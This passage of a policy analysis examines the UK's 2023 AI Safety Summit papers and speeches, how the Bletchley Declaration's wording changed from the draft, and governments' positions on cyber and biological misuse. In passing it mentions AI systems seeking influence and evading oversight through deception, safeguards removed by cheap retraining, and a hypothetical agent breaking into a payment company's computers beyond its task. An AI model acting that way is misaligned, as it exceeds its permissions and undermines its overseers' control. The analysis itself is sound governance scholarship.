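Annex B is more cautious than the discussion paper about AI's role in developing new hacking tools. The discussion paper says AI had already helped create viruses that change to avoid detection. Annex B describes experiments in evading detection and finding flaws as much less mature than tailored phishing or the copying of existing malware. It also says criminals were less likely to succeed in using AI to create novel malware. Both papers say AI was making familiar attacks easier.

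### Annex A and the scenarios

The UK government's other annex, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), looks further ahead. GO-Science wrote it, consulting more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. The paper lists eight ways in which future AI might cause harm, starting with "providing new capabilities to a malicious actor" and including poor performance, overreliance and loss of human control. It does not examine biological or cyber misuse in detail.

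GO-Science expected future risks to include larger versions of present ones, such as cyber-attacks and easier access to harmful information. It argued that work on today's problems would therefore be good preparation for later ones, and that neglecting clear near-term risks to focus on unpredictable future ones would be "inefficient". This argument fits cyber-attacks well, since better protection against phishing is useful whether or not models improve. It applies less well to biological weapons, because there had been no series of small AI-assisted incidents to learn from.

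GO-Science also warned that industry figures had commercial reasons to talk up the power of their technology, and that this was highly likely to influence their public and private statements. It was discussing human-level AI, but the point is also relevant to misuse, because some of the most specific warnings about biology had come from Anthropic. A company may be right and may know things outsiders do not, but its conflict of interest is a good reason for someone else to check its claims.

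Open release was the main policy problem in both Annex A and the longer scenarios. The UK government noted that wide access to a model increases the risk of misuse but also lets more developers look for faults. A few closed models may offer fewer opportunities for misuse, but a single undetected weakness could spread to every product built on them.

To explore such choices, GO-Science wrote five scenarios for AI in 2030. Misuse is most severe in "Unpredictable advanced AI", where open-source developers release highly capable agents with few safeguards. AI-based cyber-attacks on infrastructure and public services become much more frequent and severe, and in 2030 intelligence services begin to notice terrorist groups trying to develop biological weapons with the new tools. In "AI 'Wild West'", the systems are only moderately capable but very numerous. Criminals use them for fraud and voice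 cloning, companies lose trade secrets, and the authorities struggle with the number of cases. Some misuse continues even in "AI disappoints", where progress is slow.

In the "Unpredictable advanced AI" story, the cyber-attacks come first and cause damage, while the biological attack is still a plot when the story ends. This order matches Annex B, where digital threats are nearer-term and physical obstacles slow the others.

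The full version, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), later became Annex C. It describes a slightly stronger biological threat, in which the terrorist groups are "developing" biological weapons rather than trying to, and it seems "only a matter of time" before a plot succeeds. GO-Science did not cite new evidence for the change, which may just be storytelling.

GO-Science built these stories from five uncertainties, such as how capable AI would be and how freely people could access it. It gave each uncertainty two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. It removed those that seemed implausible or incoherent until 13 were left, and experts then voted for a final five that were varied and interesting, so the stories are not forecasts. GO-Science also assumed that the UK government would introduce no new policies, so that ministers could test their own against each story. Both "Unpredictable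 Advanced AI" and "AI 'Wild West'" have the highest possible score for open access. GO-Science therefore built the link between openness and misuse into the stories, and they cannot count as evidence for it.

Annex C has a short factual passage on misuse. GO-Science included hostile states among those who might misuse AI, which the September scoping text had not done. It also cited a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that AI was already helping criminals write more sophisticated phishing emails. The centre had also identified benefits for defenders, such as finding weaknesses and writing more secure code.

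GO-Science's example for biological and chemical plots was a pharmaceutical company whose software had generated 40,000 potentially toxic substances overnight. The software was a specialised chemistry program, and GO-Science acknowledged that the substances might not prove toxic if anybody made them. Like the discussion paper, GO-Science illustrated cyber misuse with something criminals were doing, but biological misuse with a demonstration in a neighbouring field.

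GO-Science replaced the scenarios in June 2026. *AI Scenarios 2030* still lists cyber-attacks and dual-use science among the risks that could do significant harm even without dramatic improvements in AI. The new list also includes systems operating outside human control and people's dependence on AI.

### How Sunak presented the papers

Rishi Sunak introduced the papers in a speech at the Royal Society in London on 26 October. In the speech, which the government published as *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), he said that releasing an analysis that included an assessment by the intelligence agencies was a "highly unusual step", and he called the reports "a stark warning".

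Sunak then warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and that terrorists could use it to cause more destruction. Criminals, he said, might exploit it for cyber-attacks, disinformation, fraud or child sexual abuse. He listed the loss of human control last, as the most unlikely and most extreme case.

Sunak's speech roughly reverses the emphasis in Annex B, which puts digital threats first and weapon instruction last. A politician may reasonably begin with the gravest harm, and Sunak did say "could" throughout. But he left out what officials had written about the limits of the biological threat, including the barriers in the laboratory, the supply chains and the missing comparison with web search. Someone who heard only the speech would have thought the intelligence assessment was mainly about weapons.

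The UK government's press release that day, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, followed the order in Annex B more closely. It described the summit's focus as misuse by non-state actors to carry out harms "like cyber-attacks or to design bioweapons", together with loss of control. It also acknowledged that scientists and experts held a range of views about the risks.

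Sunak did express doubt about the danger of human extinction and loss of control. After quoting a statement by AI experts about the risk of extinction, he told listeners that "this is not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over". But Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* applied the reassurance to AI risks in general. The magazine also reported experts' complaints that the government was concentrating on speculative catastrophes at the expense of harms AI was already causing.

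Sunak argued in his speech that only governments could properly assess risks to national security, a point close to Amodei's that the September scoping text had lacked. He also repeated Hogarth's line about companies marking their own homework. He used this to justify a new AI Safety Institute, which would test models for everything from bias to the most extreme risks. But he ruled out a rush to regulate, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He thus treated the gaps in the evidence as a reason both to test models and to delay legislation. The case for testing is easier to accept than the case for delay, since governments often regulate things they don't completely understand, but both depend on admitting the uncertainty that Sunak had left out of his list of dangers.

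### How the evidence for the two domains compared

The government's case was stronger for cyber than for biology. Criminals were already attacking computers every day, some of them with AI, so officials only had to show that AI was making an existing harm worse. They cited no case of anyone using a chatbot in an attempted biological attack, so the biological claim was about a harm that had not yet happened.

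Phishing also takes fewer steps than a biological attack to get from a model's answer to harm. A phishing message is ready to send as soon as the model has written it, but someone following laboratory instructions still has to overcome the obstacles that officials had described, and a mistake at any stage can end the attempt.

The cyber evidence had its own weaknesses. Much of it came from security companies, which sell protection against the threats they report. The breaches survey showed how attackers got in, but officials did not use it to measure how often AI had helped the attackers. Officials also had no controlled measure of uplift. They compared AI with web search only in the part on biology, although a would-be hacker can also find advice and ready-made programs online. The evidence showed that criminals were using AI and how it helped them, but not how much additional crime resulted.

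Putting biology beside cyber can reasonably be defended despite this difference, because a lack of past cases reveals little about very rare events. Suppose the chance of a serious biological attack were one in 1,000 each year, and AI doubled it. The chance of ten years without an attack would fall only from about 99% to 98%, so nobody could tell from a decade without one whether AI had doubled the danger. Phishing is so common that a doubling would soon be visible in the figures. If a government demanded the same record of incidents for both, it would learn about the biological risk only after a disaster.

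That defence supports testing models for biological misuse, since testing costs little compared with a pandemic, but it does not support speaking about the two risks with equal confidence.

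## From the October draft to the agreed Declaration

The UK wrote its October papers alone, but it needed other governments to agree to the Declaration. In his speech on 26 October, Sunak promised to "push hard to agree the first ever international statement" on the nature of AI's risks. Those attending had already received a draft dated 16 October. The final text kept the draft's special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, but much of the language around it became more cautious.

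Officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October, according to Milligan and Deutsch. The discussion paper came out the same day, according to its publication page, so on this timetable governments would have finished negotiating before they could read the published evidence, though they may have seen it privately. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, announced in LBC's *‘World-first’ Bletchley declaration on AI safety agreed ahead of summit* (2023) that governments had reached final agreement before the summit opened, so the roundtables at Bletchley came too late to affect the text.

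### How much of the draft is public

The National, an Emirati newspaper, also covered the draft, but it relied on what Bloomberg had seen. It put two more phrases in quotation marks, "shared approach" and "appropriate measures", as things Sunak's government wanted. "Appropriate measures" is also in the UK's list of objectives for the summit, which the UK Parliament website reproduces, so the phrase may not have come from the draft.

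Milligan and Deutsch only paraphrased the passage on cybersecurity and biotechnology, writing that Britain wanted a joint position outlining "particular concerns" about AI's impact on the two fields. Without the draft itself, nobody can tell whether other governments then made the passage stronger or weaker.

Journalists who summarise a diplomatic text leave most of it out, so a passage missing from the news reports may still have been in the draft. Milligan and Deutsch did not mention disinformation, for example, but this does not show that a government added it later. The draft can be reliably compared with the agreed Declaration only where they quoted it directly.

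The draft may not have been Britain's opening position either. Computing's *Government trying to formalise AI risks before November summit* reported that Sunak's advisers had travelled to China, the EU and the United States while trying to finish the communique. If some of those trips were before 16 October, the draft may already have contained concessions.

The final text is less in doubt. The UK government last updated its page in February 2025, but a copy of the original version from 1 November 2023 has the same wording on risk.

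### What changed

The table sets the reported passages beside their final counterparts, in the order of the Declaration.

| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Declaration of 1 November |
|---|---|---|
| General principle | "AI must be designed, developed, deployed, and used" | "AI should be designed, developed, deployed, and used" |
| Narrow AI | "specific narrow AI that could exhibit dangerous capabilities" | "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm" |
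| Misuse | "The most significant of these risks arise from potential intentional misuse" | "Substantial risks may arise from potential intentional misuse" |
| Control | "AI systems may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Cybersecurity and biotechnology | Paraphrase only: "particular concerns" about AI's impact on both | "especially concerned by such risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology" |
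| Degree of harm | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Source of harm | "the most dangerous capabilities of these AI models" | "the most significant capabilities of these AI models" |
| Developers with special responsibility | "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous frontier AI capabilities" | "AI systems which are unusually powerful and potentially harmful" |
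| Developers' plans | "measure, monitor and mitigate potentially dangerous capabilities" | "measure, monitor and mitigate potentially harmful capabilities" |
| Testing | "clear evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing" | "appropriate evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing" |

The word "dangerous" occurs four times in the published excerpts of the draft but never in the Declaration. The governments replaced it with wording about harm in three places and with "significant" in the fourth. The UK had been using the phrase "dangerous capabilities" since September to explain what the summit was about.

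"Potentially harmful" is hardly weaker than "potentially dangerous", since a dangerous thing is one that could do harm. The change to "the most significant capabilities" matters more. A model's most significant capability might be helping to design a vaccine, so the phrase gives a tester little idea of what to look for. One advantage is that it suits dual-use skills, such as finding the flaw in the online shop's code, but nothing in the Declaration indicates that the governments chose it for this reason.

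The final text also dropped the draft's ranking of risks. The draft described misuse and loss of control as the most significant risks at the frontier, while the final text describes them as "substantial" risks that "may" arise. A government that considered job losses the greatest danger from frontier AI could accept the final wording but would have had to object to the draft. After this change, the sentence on cybersecurity and biotechnology was the clearest indication of which risks took priority in that paragraph of the Declaration.

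The wording on control changed most. The quoted part of the draft covered only an AI system that might seek influence and reduce human control. The Declaration refers only to "issues of control" and "alignment", meaning how closely a system's behaviour matches what people want from it. This wording is broad enough to include people handing over too many decisions, which makes it easier to accept but much less informative about what might go wrong.

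By contrast, governments kept the phrase "potential intentional misuse" unchanged while rewriting nearly everything around it. They may have kept it because misuse was easier to agree on than the idea of a machine seeking power, but the two texts do not show what negotiators argued about.

The change from "clear" to "appropriate" metrics makes it harder for outsiders to hold a government to them, because each country can decide for itself what is appropriate. The word "appropriate" appears nine times in the Declaration, counting "context-appropriate". The change from "must" to "should" in the opening paragraph has a similar effect, although neither word would have created a legal duty in a non-binding text.

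A few changes instead strengthened the text. The final version's "serious" harm is, if anything, worse than the draft's "significant" harm. The draft, as quoted, placed a special responsibility on developers of unusually powerful and potentially dangerous capabilities. The final version places it on all developers of frontier AI and singles out the most powerful systems "in particular".

In *On the UK Summit*, a paragraph-by-paragraph review of the Declaration, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the language had softened around the issues that mattered most. On loss of control, the excerpts support this complaint. Mowshowitz also wished that the governments had written "existential" or "extinction" instead of "catastrophic". But the October draft already used "catastrophic", so the governments did not weaken that wording in the final two weeks.

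### The sentence on the two fields

The Declaration's fourth paragraph is its main passage on frontier risks. The governments first define the frontier much as the UK's guidance had. They name misuse and control as sources of substantial risk, and add that the relevant capabilities are hard to predict because nobody fully understands them. The sentence on cybersecurity and biotechnology comes next, followed by the warning of catastrophic harm. They end by calling it "especially urgent" to understand the risks and the possible responses to them.

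The definition again includes some narrow AI. As punctuated, it requires only general-purpose systems to match the most advanced models, so a program that designs proteins can count even if it can do nothing else. The special concern about biotechnology can therefore cover both of Sandbrink's categories, chatbots and design tools. The governments included only "relevant" narrow AI, but did not explain which systems were relevant.

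In the Declaration, the governments said they were "especially concerned by such risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology". "Such risks" refers to the substantial risks from both misuse and problems of control, whereas the UK's papers had mostly discussed the two fields in terms of misuse.

For example, the shop's programmer might ask an AI agent to check her website for flaws, and the agent might break into her payment company's computers to finish the job. This is a control problem in cybersecurity rather than misuse, because she did not want the agent to do that. The Declaration covers both this case and that of the snoop who asks a chatbot how to read other people's receipts. A control problem in biotechnology is harder to describe, and the Declaration gives no example.

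The phrase "in domains such as" makes cybersecurity and biotechnology examples from a longer, unwritten list. A government worried about chemical weapons could argue that the list includes chemistry, though another could correctly reply that it never agreed to anything about chemistry.

The two fields are also an odd pair, because cybersecurity is the protection of computers, while biotechnology is a whole branch of science and industry that includes the production of insulin and vaccines. The UK government used a more natural pair for the summit's roundtable on misuse, "biosecurity and cybersecurity", which both refer to protection. Milligan and Deutsch had used "biotechnology" in their paraphrase of the draft, so the draft probably contained the word by mid-October. The word is broad enough to cover laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks. It also describes an industry that the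 UK wanted to expand. In the speech in which he warned of biological weapons, Sunak announced £100 million to speed up the use of AI in finding treatments for diseases.

The sentence also covers cases "where frontier AI systems may amplify risks such as disinformation", and the words "especially concerned" apply to these too. In cybersecurity and biotechnology, the governments worried about risks arising from frontier AI, while disinformation is an existing risk that AI may increase.

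This distinction is weaker than it looks, because the discussion paper had described hacking in much the same way, as an existing problem that AI was likely to make significantly worse. On that description, cyber-attacks would fit just as well under "amplify". The separate wording for disinformation may reflect how negotiators put the sentence together more than any real difference between the risks.

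### The press release

The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), the press release that accompanied the Declaration, has a simpler version. It refers to "particular concern caused by cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation risks", without ranking the three.

This is a fair summary of which subjects worried the governments, but it omits both uses of "such as", which turns three examples into a complete list. It also omits the idea that AI amplifies disinformation. Some of the press repeated this version. For example, ITPro reported in *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* that the agreement outlined "three key areas of risk".

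The press release also contains a phrase that the governments had removed from the Declaration. Officials described developers of "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous frontier AI capabilities", using the October draft's exact words. They may have written the release from an earlier version and not updated it. Even if so, British officials were still comfortable with "dangerous" on 1 November, which is weak evidence that the pressure to remove it came from elsewhere.

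### The harms that come first

The paragraph on frontier AI follows two paragraphs on AI in daily life. The governments noted that AI was already in use in housing, employment, transport, education, health, accessibility and justice, and that it posed significant risks there. They listed matters that needed attention, such as bias and privacy, and then mentioned AI's ability to manipulate content or generate deceptive content. They called all of these issues "critically important" and affirmed "the necessity and urgency of addressing them".

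This makes it hard to claim that 28 countries and the EU ranked biological and cyber risks above bias. The governments called harms in daily life "critically important" and said they were "especially concerned" about frontier risks in certain fields, but did not say how the two phrases compared. Disinformation appears in both groups, as deceptive content in the third paragraph and by name in the fourth.

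The order was in line with remarks that day by Oliver Dowden, Britain's deputy prime minister. LBC reported that he told the BBC there were several "buckets" of risk, the first containing societal risks such as bias, disinformation and deepfakes. The UK government's press release reversed the order, describing the frontier risks at some length before adding that countries had "also noted the risks beyond frontier AI, including bias and privacy".

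The governments planned different responses to the two groups of harms. They mostly welcomed existing international bodies' work on daily-life harms, but set their own agenda of shared research and risk-based national policies for frontier risks. Mowshowitz read this as an intention to create two regimes, in which countries would act separately on ordinary AI and cooperate on frontier AI. That slightly overstates the division, because the governments also resolved to cooperate on "the broad range of risks posed by AI". But he was right that the new commitments were mostly about frontier AI.

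Neither cybersecurity nor biotechnology appears in that agenda. The Declaration names each field once, in the sentence expressing concern. The UK government's written update to Parliament of 9 November described the Declaration without mentioning either field as a risk.

### What the governments left out

Six days before the summit, Sunak warned about chemical and biological weapons, terrorists, and criminals who might use AI for cyber-attacks. The Declaration does not mention weapons of any kind, chemical or nuclear risks, terrorism or crime. It also does not contain the terms "cyber-attacks" or "dual-use", or refer to safeguards or jailbreaks.

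Some of the missing words were in use at the summit. Hogarth wrote afterwards, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, that his taskforce had addressed "the catastrophic risks from cyber, chemical, bio". Mowshowitz also reprints a joint statement in which AI scientists from China and the West wrote that users could easily get past existing safety filters, and that frontier systems "may soon be capable enough to help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction". *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it’s a solid start* (Meyer, 2023) reports that several of the Chinese academics at the summit had signed a statement calling for stricter measures, apparently the same one. Academics can write more freely than governments, so their signatures do not show that Beijing would have accepted the same language.

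The Declaration also does not say who might misuse AI. In September, the UK had limited the subject to "non-state actors", and the summit's discussion of hacking seems to have kept to that limit. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, Michael Frank contrasted this with the US debate, where many people working on AI and cybersecurity saw China as a major concern. Frank thought an argument between rivals would have been out of place after the effort to bring China to the summit. The final text avoids that argument by not naming anyone. Read literally, "intentional misuse" includes hacking by a government, but no government had to admit to it or accuse another.

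Leaving out weapons probably made agreement easier for similar reasons, although the governments gave no explanation. It also made the text less useful. The governments praised AI's potential in health and science in one paragraph and expressed concern about biotechnology two paragraphs later, but did not mention dual use, the idea that connects the two. An official who had only the Declaration could not tell whether the concern was terrorists using chatbots, careless laboratories or state weapons programmes. Sunak had wanted a statement on the nature of the risks, but the governments said almost nothing about how biotechnology could lead to the catastrophe they agreed was possible.

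### What a government accepted by agreeing

The governments that agreed to the Declaration accepted that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or accidental. They were especially concerned about the risks of misuse and loss of control in fields such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed that understanding these risks was urgent and that frontier developers had a particularly strong responsibility for safety. They also resolved to support a research network and to work with others to "identify, understand and as appropriate act".

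The Declaration does not state that AI had already made a biological attack more likely, or that any existing model made attackers more capable. It gives no probability for biological or cyber harm and does not mention the UK's discussion paper, so a government could agree to it while rejecting the paper's evidence. It encourages testing only in general terms and does not oblige anyone to test models for biological or cyber risks.

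The governments also kept the right to set their own policies, which they recognised might differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", a phrase they used twice. Meyer called the result a compromise between rivals and found "not much in here in the way of firm commitments". The legal commentator O'Keeffe (2023) agreed in *The Bletchley Declaration* that the agreement lacked "legislative teeth" but still considered it an important step towards cooperation.

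Ministers still claimed more for the Declaration. On 9 November, Donelan told the House of Commons that the countries had "agreed to measure, monitor and mitigate potentially harmful capabilities" (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023). In the Declaration, those verbs describe what developers and others might plan to do, and the governments only encouraged "all relevant actors" to be open and accountable about such plans. Replying for the opposition, Matt Rodda quoted Sunak's warnings about weapons and terrorists and pointed out that all the commitments were voluntary.

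## Governments that widened or resisted the emphasis at the summit

All 28 governments and the EU accepted the Declaration's special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Several of them also spoke at the summit about other harms, or about who would benefit from AI. These speeches came too late to change the wording, but they show what the governments cared about. There is much less evidence of what governments asked for during the negotiation, and most of it comes from Milligan and Deutsch's report on the October draft. Neither that report nor the later press reports and official statements link any change of wording, such as the removal of "dangerous", to a particular government.

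### The United States

The most prominent call for a wider agenda came from US Vice President Kamala Harris, who spoke at the American embassy in London on the first afternoon of the summit. According to the White House transcript, she started with the Declaration's two fields, warning of AI-enabled cyber-attacks "at a scale beyond anything we have seen before" and of AI-formulated biological weapons that could endanger millions of lives. She called these threats profound and said they demanded global action.

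Harris then turned to harms that people were already suffering and asked whether each was not "existential" for the victim. She described an elderly man thrown off his healthcare plan by a faulty algorithm, a woman threatened by an abusive partner with explicit deepfake photographs, and a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. Her last example was disinformation, which she called existential for democracy. She concluded that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

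Harris uses "existential" in two senses here. In debates about AI, an existential risk usually means one that threatens humanity as a whole, which losing a healthcare plan does not do, however terrible it is for the man concerned. But her conclusion does not depend on the double meaning. A government can have a duty to protect people from both wrongful imprisonment and pandemics, even though the two are different. It is harder to decide how to divide money and attention between them, and Harris did not rank them.

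Harris also never mentioned loss of control, which Sunak had treated as the most extreme danger in his speech six days earlier. She instead applied the word "existential" to cyber-attacks and biological weapons. She therefore gave these two threats at least as much weight as the British did, while arguing that addressing them was not enough.

The White House planned the contrast. Bilbassy-Charters (2023), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*, relayed a background note from an official, who wrote that many voices wanted an "overriding focus" on catastrophic threats such as cyber-attacks or bioweapons. The official explained that Harris was using her time in the United Kingdom to argue for addressing other harms as well, but did not say that the British government was one of those voices. Sunak called her speech "incredibly significant" when he received her at Downing Street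 that evening, but he was speaking as her host, so the remark is poor evidence that he agreed with it.

Britain and the United States also showed some rivalry over leadership. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) reported that Harris spoke away from the conference to get more press attention. The same day, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced an American safety institute to go with the British one. Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, called the timing of the American announcements "insensitive". A British official replied that the US government had told Britain about the institute months before, and that the two governments had planned the announcement to coincide with the summit.

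Two days before Harris's speech, President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI, which is a set of instructions to federal agencies. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), is much more precise than the Declaration about what a dangerous model would do. Biden defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. To qualify, it must also perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it does, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. He gave three examples of what such a model might do:

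- make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, produce, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enable powerful cyber-attacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets
- evade human control or oversight through deception or concealment

The first example is close to a test of uplift among beginners. The second sets a high standard. A model that found the missing check in one online shop's code would probably not meet it, but one that searched thousands of shops for similar mistakes and broke into them might.

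A model still counts even if its developer has added safeguards. Paul Scharre explained in notes for CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, that further training costing a few hundred dollars could often remove them.

Biden's definition does not cover bias or wrongful denial of healthcare, but other parts of the order do. The order's eight principles include support for workers, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy. The first principle, on safety and security, lists biotechnology, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and "other national security dangers". The US government had a narrow definition for the most dangerous models within a broad policy, consistent with what Harris said in London. The UK had instead assigned the two groups of harms to different international meetings.

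Michael Frank of CSIS pointed out that the order required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequence data at a lower level of computing power than any other kind. This rule could cover the specialised design tools that Sandbrink had distinguished from chatbots. Biden's definition would tend to miss such tools because it requires a model to be useful in a wide range of contexts.

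The order and the Declaration name the same two fields, so the US government evidently had no objection to them, but this does not show which government proposed them. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the legal database Counsel Stack. A 2026 successor keeps only part of the earlier idea. It uses cyber capabilities to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

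### The European Union and France

The European Commission's position during the drafting is the best documented of any government's, though only two sentences describe it. Milligan and Deutsch reported that the Commission pushed for a process of international collaboration on frontier safety. The EU also wanted any agreed approach to fit its own AI legislation, including a focus on misuse in cyber-attacks and on advanced systems escaping control.

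On this account, the EU shared Britain's concern about cyber-attacks and wanted to address it in its own legal framework, not to resist the British emphasis. The report does not mention biology among the EU's wishes, but such a short summary is weak evidence that European officials did not care about it. TechHQ's *To summit up* drew a sharper contrast with Britain, describing the EU as prioritising human rights and corporate transparency. Both accounts may be right, because a government can want one law to cover both hacking and human rights.

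The EU was still negotiating that law, the AI Act. Heywood (2023) reported for the law firm Taylor Wessing that negotiators had met on 24 October, the day before Britain's target for finishing the summit text, and that new disagreements over foundation models were threatening to derail the Act. The Commission therefore had a good reason to avoid international wording that opponents could quote against its bill. The Declaration's references to "applicable legal frameworks" would have suited the Commission, but also Washington and Beijing, and Milligan and Deutsch do not report who wanted that wording.

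At the summit, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promoted the EU's AI Act and a planned European AI Office, which would oversee the most advanced models and have enforcement powers. She differed with Sunak over how to respond to the risks, as he had just ruled out a rush to regulate.

Bruno Le Maire, the French finance minister, talked mostly about market power. In Bloomberg Law's *France's Le Maire Says Nvidia's AI Dominance Stifles Competition* (2023), he warned that "one single country with all the technologies" would be a failure for everyone. He complained about the dominance of Nvidia, the American company that makes most AI chips. Computer Weekly's *AI Summit not the place for human rights, says French finance minister* reported that he wanted rules that would let a "European OpenAI" emerge, and that he thought innovation had to come before regulation.

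Le Maire resisted early regulation and American dominance, but not the emphasis on cybersecurity and biotechnology. When a reporter asked about the human rights records of some signatories, he said the summit was "not the right place" to argue about them. He described the summit's key purpose as fair regulation that avoided the most significant risks, a view quite close to the British one.

Le Maire's worry about concentration could also support releasing models openly. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, chaired one of the summit's roundtables. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (2023), he observed that more accessible models raise the chance of misuse but could help stop a handful of companies from holding all the economic power. But Computer Weekly does not report Le Maire making this argument,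 and Cuéllar did not name the few delegates who, he wrote, "preached open-source orthodoxy". It is plausible, but not documented, that France defended open models at Bletchley.

### China

Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session. RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) quotes him promising a "people-centred approach" and offering to help build a global framework for governing AI. Satariano and Specia's *Global leaders warn AI could cause ‘catastrophic’ harm* reports that he also called the technology "uncertain, unexplainable" and lacking in transparency. None of these remarks is about biology or hacking.

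The Chinese delegation mainly asked for developing countries to have more say. *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023), an article in the state-run Global Times, reported that the delegation urged the others to narrow the gaps between countries in AI technology and the capacity to govern it. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* added that the delegation had promoted the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China had published in October.

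The initiative is better evidence of Beijing's view of misuse. In the text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the government called for joint efforts against misuse of AI by "terrorists, extreme forces, and transnational organized criminal groups". These are all non-state actors, so Beijing limited the subject in the same way as the UK.

China and Britain were further apart on access. China also called for every country to have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever its size or social system. It wanted AI technologies to be publicly available "under open-source terms", according to the copy on the Chinese security website Secrss. British officials had treated open release as one of the main ways dangerous capabilities might spread.

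This disagreement did not simply divide China from the West, because at least one prominent Chinese participant put his name to a summary that included a characteristically British concern. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the second roundtable, on unpredictable advances. The UK government summary of that discussion warns that nobody can withdraw an open model with dangerous capabilities after its release, and expresses particular concern about misuse. Zeng attended as a scientist and was not stating Beijing's position.

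The passage on loss of control changed most after the October draft, and its language became softer. Wu's public remarks suggest that China did not seek this change, since he argued for keeping humans in control. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) later reported that Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had both called for measures to prevent loss of control. These statements do not establish what Chinese negotiators asked for in October 2023, because a government can favour human control and still dislike a sentence about machines that seek influence.

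Biological misuse was probably easier for rivals to discuss than cyber misuse. Britain, China and the United States had all joined the Biological Weapons Convention, but they had no comparable treaty banning states from hacking each other. Frank, in his review for CSIS, expected agreement on biological safety to be "reasonably easy". He reasoned that every country at Bletchley belonged to the convention, although Israel, which attended, did not.

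### India, Brazil and the African governments

ThePrint's *India looks at AI with prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability* (2023) reported that Rajeev Chandrasekhar, India's junior technology minister, was due to join the roundtable on biological and cyber misuse. But his opening speech in the plenary was about harm to users and the accountability of online platforms. He argued that governments had let innovation get ahead of regulation on social media, and that this had led to toxicity, misinformation and "weaponisation". Le Maire drew nearly the opposite lesson a day later.

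Chandrasekhar also wanted a coalition of nations, rather than one or two countries, to shape the rules. His subjects for the second day were disinformation and election security. IndiaAI (2023), a government portal, reported that he returned that day to user trust and platform accountability. India thus widened the agenda towards societal harms. The Declaration also mentions disinformation, but these reports do not connect India with that clause.

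Nigeria's minister for the digital economy, Bosun Tijani, emphasized AI's opportunities. Condia, a technology news site, quotes him describing AI as a historic chance to spread access to knowledge for development, provided countries built it safely, ethically and inclusively.

Computer Weekly lists Brazil and Kenya among the governments that agreed to the Declaration. Their agreement shows that they accepted its concern about cyber and biological misuse, but not how they ranked that concern against other problems. Cuéllar says Brazil, India, Indonesia and China joined a commitment to test models before release. He seems to have merged the Declaration with the next day's testing statement, which none of the four joined.

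In the chair's summary, the UK government reported that participants had raised the position of developing countries, which may lack the technology to build AI but will still feel its effects. It did not say which countries raised this concern. Britain and its partners responded with an £80 million programme, announced in the UK government's *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development using AI* (2023), to support local expertise and computing power, beginning in Africa. The programme addressed access to AI's benefits and did not change the summit's list of dangers.

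These governments could have objected to the narrow agenda more strongly than their ministers are reported to have done. The UK had justified leaving bias and job losses out of the summit partly by pointing to other international bodies. Frank's review for CSIS names nine countries at Bletchley that did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership: China, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. Only Ukraine among them belonged to the Council of Europe, which Britain had also named. Because Britain had chosen the subjects at Bletchley, a Kenyan minister worried about jobs would have had to rely on the United Nations or on bodies Kenya did not belong to.

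### The roundtables and the argument over priorities

Canada's industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, chaired the first roundtable, on misuse. According to the UK government summary, the group concluded that GPT-4 and similar systems made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated people to carry out cyber-attacks or design biological or chemical weapons. The group thought these systems were very likely to become more capable and accessible to such people. Companies had begun to add safeguards, but the group wanted governments to act as well, especially on testing.

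The phrase "slightly easier" is much more restrained than Sunak's speech, but it still goes beyond the published evidence on biology. A week earlier, British officials had written that nobody knew whether models gave people more help than web search. The summary cites no new study, and it applies a single estimate to hacking and to weapons even though the evidence on hacking was better. The group called the risks "significant" and asked for "global and decisive action now". A slight effect alone does not justify that urgency, so the justification has to be either the forecast that models would improve or how bad a biological attack would be.

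Canada was concerned with more than misuse. In a statement released through CNW, its government stressed the importance of testing models against critical risks to both national security and society.

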